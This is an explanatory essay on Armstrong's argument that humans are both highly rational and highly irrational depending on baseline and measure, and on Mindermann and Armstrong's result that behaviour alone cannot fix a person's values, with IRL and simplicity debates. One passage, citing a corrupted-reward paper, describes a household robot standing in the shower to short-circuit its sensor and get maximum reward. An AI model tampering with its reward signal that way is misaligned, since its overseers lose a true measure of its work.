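# Armstrong's "Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational" and normative assumptions

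## Why the post says humans are both very rational and very irrational

Stuart Armstrong's *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* is a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Armstrong thinks the old question of whether people are mainly rational or mainly irrational has no answer until someone specifies what people are being compared with, and on what scale. He holds that humans score almost nothing by one standard and do astonishingly well by another, and that both verdicts are correct.

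Armstrong has worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at the University of Oxford. In a more technical paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong argued that nobody can work out what a person values from behaviour alone, without assumptions about which of the person's acts are mistakes. The post makes a different argument that is easy to confuse with this one. In it, Armstrong treats human values as given and considers only how well people serve them, without discussing how to split behaviour into values and biases.

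A *policy* is a complete description of what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never arise. A *reward function* represents what the agent values by giving a number to each action in each situation. Since no agent can be sure how its actions will turn out, the usual way to judge a policy is by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of all possible courses of events, each multiplied by its probability under that policy. Armstrong writes V for a reward or utility function that captures human preferences, a mix of wealth, security, status, happiness, friendship, romance, sex and so on. Armstrong thinks it doesn't matter too much which adequate V one picks.

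### Next to the best possible agent

Armstrong starts by comparing humans with an agent that maximises V and has no limits on its reasoning. Such an agent could work out new biology from physics and some research articles, cure several diseases, and become rich and respected as a result. It could run a media campaign to make itself popular, or design drugs that left it both very happy and very productive. It could also write a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and set it to optimise the world for V. The agent would be more effective than any program it could write, so what the superintelligence could achieve is only a lower bound on what the agent could. Armstrong suggests that people don't notice how far they fall short of such an agent partly because they only ever consider a tiny fraction of the actions open to them.

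To put a number on the gap, Armstrong gives a random agent V = 0 and the unboundedly rational maximiser V = 1. Utility has no natural zero and no natural unit, so these two reference points do real work. In effect the score is

score = (value of the human policy − value of random behaviour) ÷ (value of the best policy − value of random behaviour)

where "value" means expected utility. Armstrong's guess is that a human scores "maybe" 1/10^100, or less. On that scale nobody could tell a human from an agent that picks its actions by rolling dice.

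Armstrong does not derive the figure, and how small it should be depends a great deal on the shape of V. Suppose V mostly measures one person's comfort and levels off once that person has health, money and good company. A contented human might then already achieve a fair part of the maximum, and the best possible agent could add only so much. To get a ratio like 10^100, V has to keep climbing steeply as the agent gains control of more of the world. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a V that grew only in proportion to the amount of matter put to good use would not reach that ratio through matter alone. Humans would still count as very irrational if they achieved one part in a million of the maximum, but some reasonable choices of V would not give even that result, so the remark that the choice hardly matters is too quick.

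### Next to chance

To argue that humans are very rational, Armstrong looks closely at the small stretch between humans and randomness, and changes the scale to *optimisation power*. This scale measures, in bits, how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved. An outcome in the best half counts for one bit, one in the best quarter for two, and one in the best thousandth for about ten. In general, if a share s of outcomes is at least as good, the agent has log₂(1/s) bits.

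Armstrong's example is walking to a door. Suppose the walk takes twenty actions (it really takes far more). If the walker has at least two options at each step, and only one of them continues the walk, a random agent will produce the whole sequence at most once in 2^20 tries, or about once in a million. Walking to the door therefore adds at least twenty bits. The rest of a day's movements, planning, eating and conversations bring the total to thousands of bits. Armstrong writes that humans have perhaps directed the world into the top 1/10^100 of outcomes, or an even smaller region. That fraction is equivalent to only about 332 bits, or seventeen walks to the door.

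The calculation somewhat overcounts the bits. Picking out one exact sequence of twenty two-way choices takes twenty bits, but many different sequences end at the same door. If a thousand of them did, reaching the door would take about ten bits. The bits from separate walks also add up only to the extent that each arrival makes things better by the standard of V. Still, real movement involves far more than twenty actions, most with more than two alternatives, so a total in the thousands is easy to believe.

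More awkwardly, animals also do well on this scale. A dog that crosses the room earns about as many bits for the walk as its owner does. Armstrong grants this and attributes the human advantage to longer-term planning, "rather extreme social skills", and the ability to absorb new information and come up with new ideas and designs. But a good part of the human total comes from walking about and eating, so a high score is weak evidence of what most people mean when they call somebody rational.

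### How both verdicts can be true

The following example, which is not from the post, makes it easy to check that the two claims are consistent. Suppose there are 10^200 possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and the outcome of rank k is worth 1/k. The best outcome is then worth 1 and the second best 1/2. We can compare an agent that reaches the outcome of rank 10^100 with one that draws an outcome at random and one that always gets the best.

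| Agent | Value | Share of outcomes at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 5 × 10^-198 on average | typically about half | about 1 bit |
| Reaches rank 10^100 | 10^-100 | 10^-100 | about 332 bits |
| Best possible | 1 | 10^-200 | about 664 bits |

Measured by value, the middle agent gets 10^-100 of what was available, which is almost nothing. Measured by optimisation power, it is in the top 10^-100 of outcomes and halfway up the scale. The agent, the world and V are the same in both columns.

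The two verdicts differ because optimisation power depends only on the order of the outcomes, while expected utility also depends on how far apart their values are. If the order stays the same but the outcome of rank k is worth 1 − k/10^200, value falls evenly from top to bottom. The middle agent still has its 332 bits, but its value is now within 10^-100 of perfect, and a random agent gets about a half. So the verdicts differ only when V rises very sharply near the top, with the last few steps up the ranking worth more than everything below them. Armstrong's stories about curing diseases and building a superintelligence are, in effect, an argument that human values have that shape.

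The table shows that the baseline and the scale are separate choices, though they can look like one because Armstrong changes both at the same time. Measured in bits, the middle agent is about 332 above chance and also about 332 below the best. Measured in value, it does about 10^97 times as well as chance, but the difference between them is only 10^-100.

A claim like "humans are 80% rational" is incomplete without a baseline and a measure, and two people who use different ones may not be disagreeing. Once V, the baseline and the measure are fixed, how well a given policy does is a matter of fact rather than taste, and people can be wrong about it. Some baselines are also more useful than others. For example, knowing that savers fall short of an unbounded superintelligence is of little use to someone designing a pension scheme.

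A comment under the post applies the point to AI. The commenter writes that any realistic system, with the computing resources it has, will solve some simple problems perfectly, fail on others that are too big for brute force, and have its own heuristics and biases. The commenter thinks this is a problem for attempts to predict a superintelligence's behaviour by assuming it will be rational. A single rationality score is also misleading, for people as well as AI, because it averages over tasks. A mind that is excellent at one task and hopeless at another can get the same average as one that is mediocre at both.

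### Whether anyone can be rational beyond their means

Elsewhere in the comments, a reader objects that the post sets the standard unfairly high. Doing everything on Armstrong's list would take enormous effort, with no certainty of success, and living that way would leave a normal person bored and in pain. People also have limited intelligence, so they "can only be rational within the limits" of it. We wouldn't call a man irrational for failing to fly away from a lion, but we might if he went into the forest without a gun he could have brought.

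The point about boredom and pain is a weak objection. If V treats suffering as bad, as any adequate version should, then a V-maximiser will look for a less miserable way to reach the same ends. The point about limits is more serious. A commenter in the thread dismisses it because the phrase about limits "can mean anything, excuse any error, bias, and failure". The objector answers that reaching the right view sometimes takes more energy than the view is worth. On this account, settling on a V is such a case, so what humans do, given their means, is "not quite that irrational".

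Each side is partly right, and a third baseline, *bounded optimality*, shows where. It compares an agent with the best that any agent with the same computing resources could do. The idea comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Humans*, Tom Griffiths, a professor at Princeton, relates it to resource rationality, his own approach to human thinking. He wants a better model of how rational agents should act with limited cognitive resources, both to understand human cognition and to build AI systems that can understand it.

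A shopper might always buy the larger packet, assuming that it costs less per gram. An unbounded agent would compare every price in the shop instantly and without effort. For a human the comparison takes time and attention, and if those are worth more than the likely saving, grabbing the larger packet may be the best available policy. But if glancing at the unit price on the shelf is just as quick and gives better results, the habit is a mistake even for a bounded agent. Limits therefore excuse only the errors that no other way of using the same brain would have avoided with a reasonable amount of time and attention.

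The change of baseline can greatly alter a score. The earlier agent obtained 10^-100 of the maximum. If the best policy for a mind of its size would have obtained 2 × 10^-100, the agent scores about one half against that policy.

The complaint about excuses still applies, because someone has to specify the person's resources. If the description covers only the brain's speed and memory, much human behaviour will probably count as error. As it adds the person's habits, beliefs and moods, they could have done less and less differently. If it includes everything about the person, the only possible policy is the one they followed, so they count as perfectly rational whatever they did. Bounded optimality is a useful standard to the extent that people agree on the limits before looking at the errors they would like to excuse. Even then, it can't quickly settle how rational humans are, since nobody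 knows what the best policy for a human brain would be.

### Consistency as a measure

Measuring expected utility or optimisation power requires V. Another tradition, common in economics, checks only whether an agent's preferences are consistent with each other. In *Most Minds are Irrational*, David Manheim gives the example of a shopper who would rather have a candy bar than two dollars, yet in the same circumstances will sell a candy bar for one dollar. By repeatedly buying and selling candy bars, this person can lose all their money and gain nothing. Economists call this a money pump. To avoid it, an agent needs *transitive* preferences, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

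Manheim counts how rare such preferences would be if they arose at random. With k items there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair the agent prefers one item or the other. That makes 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of preferences. The transitive ones are those that put all the items in a single order, and there are k! of these (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). With three items, six sets out of eight pass, and the other two go round in a circle. The share drops quickly after that:

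- with 4 items, 24 sets out of 64, or 37.5%
- with 6 items, 720 out of 32,768, or 2.2%
- with 10 items, about 3.6 million out of 35 trillion, or roughly 1 in 10 million.

Consistent preferences over ten items are therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, much like a person's walk to the door. But transitivity only describes what an agent would choose, not whether it gets what it wants or whether what it wants is good. Someone who prefers ten foods in order from most to least poisonous still has transitive preferences.

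Manheim points out that the count also depends on a baseline. The result is a share of all possible sets of pairwise preferences, and nobody's preferences are drawn uniformly from that collection. Manheim doubts that anyone who claimed to prefer an apple to a million dollars would mean it. If the collection had contained only orderings, every agent in it would have been rational by definition. *Most Minds are Irrational* suggests counting only agents that some process of optimisation could produce, such as chess programs trained on real games, which would play far better than programs that move at random. Manheim thinks that doing this properly would require formalising large parts of learning theory, and does not pursue the idea.

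## How the same behaviour fits opposite values

In his post, Armstrong takes V as given. In practice, someone has to work out what a person values, often mainly from what the person does. Researchers call the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. It appeals to engineers because an expert who can't write a formula for well-scrambled eggs can still show a robot how to make them. The usual methods assume that people act in their own best interests, apart from random mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong ask how much we can learn from behaviour without that assumption.

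### A machine with two buttons

Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes a simple machine that can press two buttons, B0 and B1. It starts by pressing B0 over and over. An outside observer has a third button, X, and each push of X makes the machine switch to its other button. After a large number of turns it shuts off. That is the machine's whole program, so it has no hidden workings left to discover. At least three reward functions still fit it:

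- The machine values pressing B0. Pushing X then forces it to act against its values, like coercive brain surgery.
- The machine values pressing B1. It starts out under some constraint, and pushing X frees it, as if from "annoying social obligations".
- The machine values B0 when the observer has pushed X an even number of times, and B1 when the number is odd. Pushing X changes its tastes, and it is fully rational throughout.

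One commenter objects that the puzzle leaves out biology. In the commenter's view, if pushing X lowered a human's evolutionary fitness, that would be a sign of damage and would favour coercion as the explanation. If fitness stayed the same, the better explanation would be a change of taste. This assumes that whatever lowers fitness is a malfunction, but people who decide not to have children lower their fitness, and few of us would conclude that they are mistaken about what they want.

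### Splitting behaviour into values and planning

Mindermann and Armstrong describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. One planner might always take the best action, another might look only a day ahead, and another might do the opposite of what the reward function recommends. If the agent's policy is π, the pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π when

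p(R) = π

and such a pair is a *decomposition* of the policy.

In this setup, the observer's job is as easy as possible because the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy. Watching for longer adds nothing, and asking the person doesn't help either, because their answers are part of the policy.

A small example, not from the paper, shows how much remains undetermined. Someone chooses cake over salad at night and running over resting in the morning. Suppose the action they value in each situation is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and their rationality score is the share of situations in which they take the action worth 1.

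| What the person values | Planner that produces the behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and running | Always takes the better action | 100% |
| Health (salad and running) | Takes the better action in the morning and the worse one at night | 50% |
| Comfort (cake and rest) | Takes the better action at night and the worse one in the morning | 50% |
| Salad and rest | Always takes the worse action | 0% |

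The baseline and the measure are the same in every row, and only the values change. In *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational*, Armstrong instead keeps the values V fixed and changes the baseline and the measure. A claim about how rational somebody is therefore has to specify all three. Two people could agree on how to score the cake eater and still give scores of 100% and 0%, because they disagree about whether eating the cake was a mistake.

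### Why no reward function is ruled out

The table is a special case of a general theorem: for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. This planner gives p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π.

The converse part of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π at all, then some reward function makes it do so. Mindermann and Armstrong call the proof trivial, and it is, since that is what "can produce" means. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function and few planners, but it does rule out many *pairs* of planner and reward function. Someone who is sure that the cake eater always takes the better action can therefore conclude that the cake eater values cake and running. If they are instead sure that the cake eater values health, they can conclude that the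 cake eater's decision-making goes wrong at night.

Mindermann and Armstrong identify three *degenerate pairs*, decompositions that trivially reproduce the policy. Their reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the *anti-greedy* planner takes the one with the lowest. The *regret* of a policy under a given reward function is the value lost by following it instead of the best policy.

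| Pair | Reading of the cake eater | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and eats cake and runs anyway | 0 |
| Greedy planner with R_π | Wants to do exactly what they do | 0 |
| Anti-greedy planner with −R_π | Dislikes everything they do, and always does it | 1 |

Mindermann and Armstrong give the last figure as −1, but they define regret as the best available value minus the value achieved, which here is 0 − (−1) = 1.

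Reversing both signs also works on sensible decompositions. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so whenever (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too. In the cake example, the reversal turns the person who values health into the one who values comfort, and both score 50%.

One commenter under Armstrong's post thinks a single ordinary action is enough to rule out such odd reward functions. That morning, the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, but could have stabbed themselves instead. The reversed reward functions imply that the commenter wanted to be stabbed, which the commenter considers reason enough to discard them. Armstrong replies that rejecting any particular reward function is easy. Saying that humans have preferences, and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, already removes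 all three degenerate pairs. But a great many other reward functions remain, and Armstrong thinks finding the right one takes a huge amount of further information. The commenter answers that a few natural tests might leave a much smaller proportion of harmful candidates, which could be good enough.

The theorem doesn't settle that dispute, because it covers only the case with no assumptions. But the sandwich is evidence against the reversed values only for someone who already believes that people seldom choose what they most want to avoid.

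### What a wrong guess can cost

It makes no practical difference which of two physics theories people use if the theories agree about every possible observation. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong contrasts this with sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour, where the choice can matter. Every row of the cake table predicts the same behaviour in the evening and the morning, but an assistant that does the shopping should buy cake according to some rows and salad according to others.

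The size of the possible loss comes from a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which considers agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If every kind of error is possible, the robot cannot work out what to do, because the shower reading might be correct and the reading for baking cakes false.

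They prove that, whatever policy an agent follows, some possible true reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent act for t steps. If every kind of error is possible, R and 1 − R can both lie behind the same observed signal, so the agent behaves identically in either case. Let G be the total its policy earns under R, and let M and m be the totals of the best and worst policies. Under 1 − R, a policy that earned G earns t − G, and the policy that was worst becomes the best, earning t − m. So

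regret under R = M − G

regret under 1 − R = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies completes the proof.

Mindermann and Armstrong apply this to human behaviour, with an unknown planner in place of the unknown fault. The step is small, and a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper thought this part contained little new and advised them to emphasise the part on simplicity instead.

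In the cake example, suppose the assistant decides both what the person eats and how they spend the morning. It can lose at most 2, and it loses that much if it copies the person and they value salad and rest. If it tosses a fair coin for each decision, it expects to lose 1 whichever row is true. That is half the maximum, so no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Without assumptions about the planner, knowing everything the person would do therefore gives no better guarantee than a coin toss. This applies only to the worst case, and an assistant that thinks few people value salad and rest can expect to do much better than chance.

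Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, since if every error is possible, the signal need not have any connection to the truth. They take the result as a reason to specify which errors can occur.

Mindermann and Armstrong also describe the problem as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without some extra assumption. Here behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison is somewhat loose, because Hume was writing about morality, whereas whether a person wants to be healthy may be an ordinary fact about their psychology. But inferring values from behaviour requires a similar extra assumption, because facts about what someone did don't imply that any of it was a mistake.

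They also put the point in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, an observer has to average over the possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

The left-hand side is undefined without P(p), the probability of each planner. Suppose an observer considers only two reward functions, cake-and-running and salad-and-rest, and initially finds them equally likely. If the observer gives 90% probability to the planner that always takes the better action and 10% to the one that always takes the worse, they end up 90% confident in cake-and-running after seeing the behaviour. An observer with those percentages reversed ends up 90% confident in salad-and-rest. Both have used the evidence correctly, and observing more behaviour will not bring their conclusions closer together.

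### What remains unclear about a rational agent

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its reward function. This older problem is milder, and Amin and Singh (2016) divide it into two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

*Representational* ambiguity comes mostly from the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second. A reward function that gives every state the same value also can't be ruled out, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

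*Experimental* ambiguity arises when the agent's surroundings don't separate two possible goals. If a mouse always runs to the end of a maze where there is both cheese and a warm corner, it might want either. An experimenter can test this by rebuilding the maze with the cheese at one end and the warm corner at the other. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can create any environment needs only a small number of well-chosen ones to recover a rational agent's reward function, apart from the units.

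Another form of ambiguity comes from *shaping*. Let h be any function that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward r by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

where β, a number below 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. At each step the agent receives a credit for the state it reaches, and at the next step it pays the credit back. Over the long run everything cancels except the −h of the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that for one standard kind of rational agent, in a single known environment, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a shaping term.

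New environments can also reduce this ambiguity. The credit depends on which states are likely to come next, so a term that cancels in one environment may not cancel in another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to identify the rewards up to a constant.

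None of this helps when the planner is unknown. Since −p(−R) = p(R) in every environment, a mouse that loves cheese and always takes the best route by its own values makes the same turns in every maze as one that hates cheese and always takes the worst route by its own values. Mindermann and Armstrong write that their ambiguity "cannot be resolved by observing the agent's policy in enough environments". Amin and Singh's experiments succeed because the researchers assume that the agent behaves optimally in each environment, which rules out the cheese-hating mouse.

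### How economists and IRL researchers restrict the problem

Economists have long worked on a version of the same task, called *dynamic discrete choice*: inferring preferences from people's choices over time. Rawat and Rust's survey (August 2026) compares that work with IRL. Both fields start by assuming that people maximise expected reward, and they use nearly the same equations, in which better actions are more probable but not certain. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to considerations that the observer can't see, while IRL researchers usually model it as a preference for varied behaviour.

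Even then the reward isn't unique. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits the data perfectly and makes the observed behaviour optimal, but it closely resembles R_π and explains just as little.

With ten states and three actions in each, there are thirty rewards to find, but behaviour supplies only twenty independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in a state must add up to one. Economists often make up the difference by treating the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, as known. In Rust's work on when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new one is part of the model. Economists can then work out the remaining rewards from behaviour, given the discount factor β and the way actions change the state.

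Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". The two views are compatible. In the environment that produced the data, the wrong anchor only adds a shaping term and doesn't change the predicted behaviour. But the prediction may be wrong if the environment changes, for example when an economist uses the model to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars.

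Sometimes researchers can assume a reward function and infer the mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They then estimated what players believed about where to serve and attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. The method is persuasive because hardly anyone doubts that professionals want to win, but people's aims are much less obvious when they are choosing what to eat.

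Rawat and Rust accept that humans are not perfect optimisers. They mention that the program AlphaZero can beat any human at chess, and say there is still "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. The standard methods of both fields would assume that the cake was probably the better choice, so no anchor could lead a researcher using them to conclude that the cake eater valued health and made a mistake.

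## Whether simplicity can pick out the right values

Scientists also face more explanations than their evidence can rule out. Every measurement so far fits the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday, but scientists reject it because it adds an exception that isn't needed to explain any observation. They are applying *Occam's razor*, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Some theorems show that nothing can be learned without assumptions. A preference for simplicity is usually enough of an assumption to make learning possible, so one might hope that it would also pick out a person's real values.

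People seem to use Occam's razor to judge each other's motives. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gives the example of someone who apparently cares about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. Many of us would conclude that this person wants to look caring, which is simpler than supposing that they do care and adding a separate excuse for each lapse.

Mindermann and Armstrong nevertheless argue that simplicity isn't enough. They prove part of their case, and Kokotajlo's objections concern the part they don't prove.

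### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. One line of code can print "ab" a million times, so that string is simple despite its length. Two million letters typed at random usually have no program much shorter than the text itself. Researchers commonly turn lengths into probabilities by giving a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the prior probability. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines this approach, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff.

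The length of the shortest program for an object depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter, so the lengths of an object's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. For two fixed languages, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as sequences get longer. But Sterkenburg warns that once the object is fixed, someone can choose two languages that make the difference as large as they like. Mindermann and Armstrong mention a language in which the single character 0 stands for the planner and reward function we hope to find, and all other pairs have extremely long programs.

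*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the usual defence, that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. Suppose a language gives a wrong theory a head start of ten bits. If the right theory predicts each yes-or-no result and the wrong one does no better than a coin flip, the wrong theory loses one bit per result, so its head start is gone after ten results.

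That defence fails for values, because all compatible pairs predict exactly the same policy. Sterkenburg even doubts that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff's method reliable. The proof of reliability needs every hypothesis in a very large class to have some weight, and the data then shift weight toward the hypotheses that predict well. Data can't distinguish between compatible pairs, so simplicity alone would have to pick out the right one.

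### What Mindermann and Armstrong prove

Mindermann and Armstrong exclude rigged languages by requiring that a few operations take little code to write. These include running a planner on a reward function, wrapping a policy in a planner that ignores its input, and reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function. A language is *c-reasonable* if turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its mirror image (−p, −R), adds at most c bits. Most ordinary programming languages should be c-reasonable for a fairly small c, since each operation takes only a few lines.

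Their Proposition 7 is that, in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. Let (p, R) be that simplest pair, with a length of m bits. A planner can ignore its own input, run p on R and output the result, which is the policy π. Combined with a reward of zero for everything, this planner makes a degenerate pair of at most m + c bits. No compatible pair is shorter than m bits, so the degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. The same argument applies to the greedy and anti-greedy planners.

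Proposition 8 is that (−p, −R) is within c bits of (p, R) in complexity for every compatible pair (p, R), including whichever pair correctly describes the person.

Both proofs are sound, and very short once we accept the definition of a reasonable language. But Proposition 7 doesn't show that a degenerate pair is the *shortest*, because its proof builds the degenerate pairs from the shortest pair, whatever that is.

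Some degenerate pairs are slow to run, which could be a reason to reject them. The greedy planner checks the reward of every available action, and the reward function R_π runs the whole policy each time to see whether the action matches, so choosing among twenty actions means running the policy twenty times. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong therefore consider measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. The planner that always outputs π avoids the penalty because it runs the policy only once. The greedy planner avoids it too if it can read the reward function's source code, recognise code that merely wraps a policy, and run that policy directly. Mindermann and Armstrong only sketch the proof, but the trick looks hard to block.

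Other repairs have similar problems. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow hybrids. In one hybrid, the cake eater wants nothing in the evening but eats cake anyway, and in the morning wants to do exactly what they do.

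### What they only argue for

For the razor to mislead us, the pair that people would endorse has to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. An endorsed pair is one that agrees with human judgements about what someone wants and which of their acts are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong state as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) that its complexity is not close to the minimum. They can't prove this, because nobody has a formal definition of an endorsed pair, and having one would probably solve the original problem. They offer three reasons:

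- Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An endorsed pair has to fix the size of every such effect in every situation.
- Judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one endorsed pair therefore takes information about whoever is judging, as well as about the person they judge.
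- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple, explicit rule that leads from behaviour to values.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper criticized this part of the submitted version, which relied on a formal assumption that the facts about a person's biases remain complex even when we know the policy. The reviewer called it "a strong assumption that is not justified", but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score.

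### Kokotajlo's reply

In a reply on LessWrong, Kokotajlo defends the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, his name for the claim that the endorsed pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. He doesn't believe the hypothesis, but thinks Mindermann and Armstrong have given little reason to reject it.

Their proofs are compatible with the hypothesis. A planner that always outputs π has to contain some program for π. If the shortest such program runs the endorsed planner on the endorsed reward function, then the degenerate pair consists of the endorsed pair plus some extra code, and a search that starts with the shortest programs will find the endorsed pair first.

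Kokotajlo thinks the three reasons for the conjecture don't address this point. Intricate biases make the endorsed pair complex, but they also make the policy complex, and the difference between the two is what matters. The endorsed pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. Finally, a rule could be short even if people have failed to find it for a long time.

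To show that the argument proves too much, Kokotajlo applies it to physics. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L the laws, and E everything that ever happens, so that L(C) = E. This split has degenerate versions too. The universe might begin as an empty void with a law that E happens, or the initial conditions might be E itself with a law that does nothing. Both versions are only slightly longer than the shortest pair that produces E. The true laws are also complicated and contain more information than the events, and physicists haven't found them yet. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that we can't use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics.

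Armstrong answers that physicists are trying to predict, and with unlimited data and reasoning they could succeed. Someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to separate that person's values from their mistakes. Kokotajlo replies that physicists also want to know what *would* have happened. If the only law is that E happens, posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. We need the right split to get a sensible answer, even if we already know all of history.

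Another commenter makes a better case against the parallel. Laws take the state of the world at one moment and give the next, so history contains a vast number of examples of the same laws working on different inputs, and physicists can create more by changing the starting conditions of an experiment. But we only ever see a person's planner working on one reward function, and psychologists can't give someone new values to see how the same planner handles them. The success of Occam's razor in physics is therefore weak evidence that it will work for values. This doesn't show that the conjecture is true, though, because the argument doesn't address the length of the endorsed pair.

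### Whether the endorsed pair has to be longer

Armstrong's main answer uses an analogy with zipped files. Suppose one file unzips to a picture and a blank page, and another unzips to the same picture and a second, detailed one. If both files are as small as possible, and the second picture doesn't simply follow from the first, the file with two pictures must be larger. The shared picture is the policy, and the extra one is the full set of facts about which actions are biased and by how much. An endorsed pair gives us both, while a degenerate pair gives us the policy and almost nothing else, since its regret is the same at every step.

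Kokotajlo thinks this begs the question. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the facts about bias *do* follow from the shortest program for the policy, and the second picture adds almost no complexity. Armstrong accepts that this is possible, but he thinks the claim needs support, and he counts the failure to find a simple way of getting from policy to biases as evidence against it.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a rule can be short and still impossible to apply. "Take the simplest pair that produces this policy" is a short rule, and it gives the right answer if the hypothesis is true. But nobody has tried it on a human being, and nobody could, because there is no general method for finding shortest programs.

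Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has another reason to doubt the hypothesis. Suppose there are N decompositions about as complex as the right one. Unless there is a special reason for the right one to be the simplest, the chance that it is the simplest is about 1/N, which is close to zero. Shah can imagine such a reason in physics, which may really run on simple laws that work from any starting point, but he would be "astonished" if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo answers that similar complexity is not the same complexity. Adding a small twist to a theory makes it longer, so a search for the simplest theory won't select the twisted version.

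Whether Shah is right depends on where the rivals come from. If they are all twisted versions of the endorsed pair, the endorsed pair will be the shortest however many there are. But if people don't work by feeding a reward function into a planner, the endorsed pair need not be the shortest. The shortest full description of someone's behaviour might be closer to a simulation of their brain, with nothing marked as a value or a mistake. An endorsed pair would then be longer, because it would need the markings as well as the simulation. Kokotajlo himself expects something like this. He thinks better theories of the mind will probably divide it into many components, and people will have to debate which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on.

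Kokotajlo also worries that a universe with fairly simple laws might contain beings who simulate ours and write a person's policy somewhere in flaming letters. A program that runs that universe until the letters appear and then reads them could be a very short program for the policy, but we would learn nothing from it about the person's values. He suggests that counting running time might help, but isn't sure.

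Armstrong thinks that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as degenerate would take their place. He thinks that by the time we had excluded every bad pair, we would have specified the right one by hand. Kokotajlo answers that if the endorsed pair is the simplest, we don't need to exclude the longer pairs. So this disagreement also depends on the length of the endorsed pair.

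### The dispute in numbers

In a made-up example, the shortest program for someone's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and each degenerate pair is 50 bits longer.

| | If the endorsed pair is the shortest route to the policy | If the endorsed pair is 200,000 bits longer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Each degenerate pair | 1,000,050 bits | 1,000,050 bits |
| Endorsed pair | 1,000,000 bits | 1,200,000 bits |
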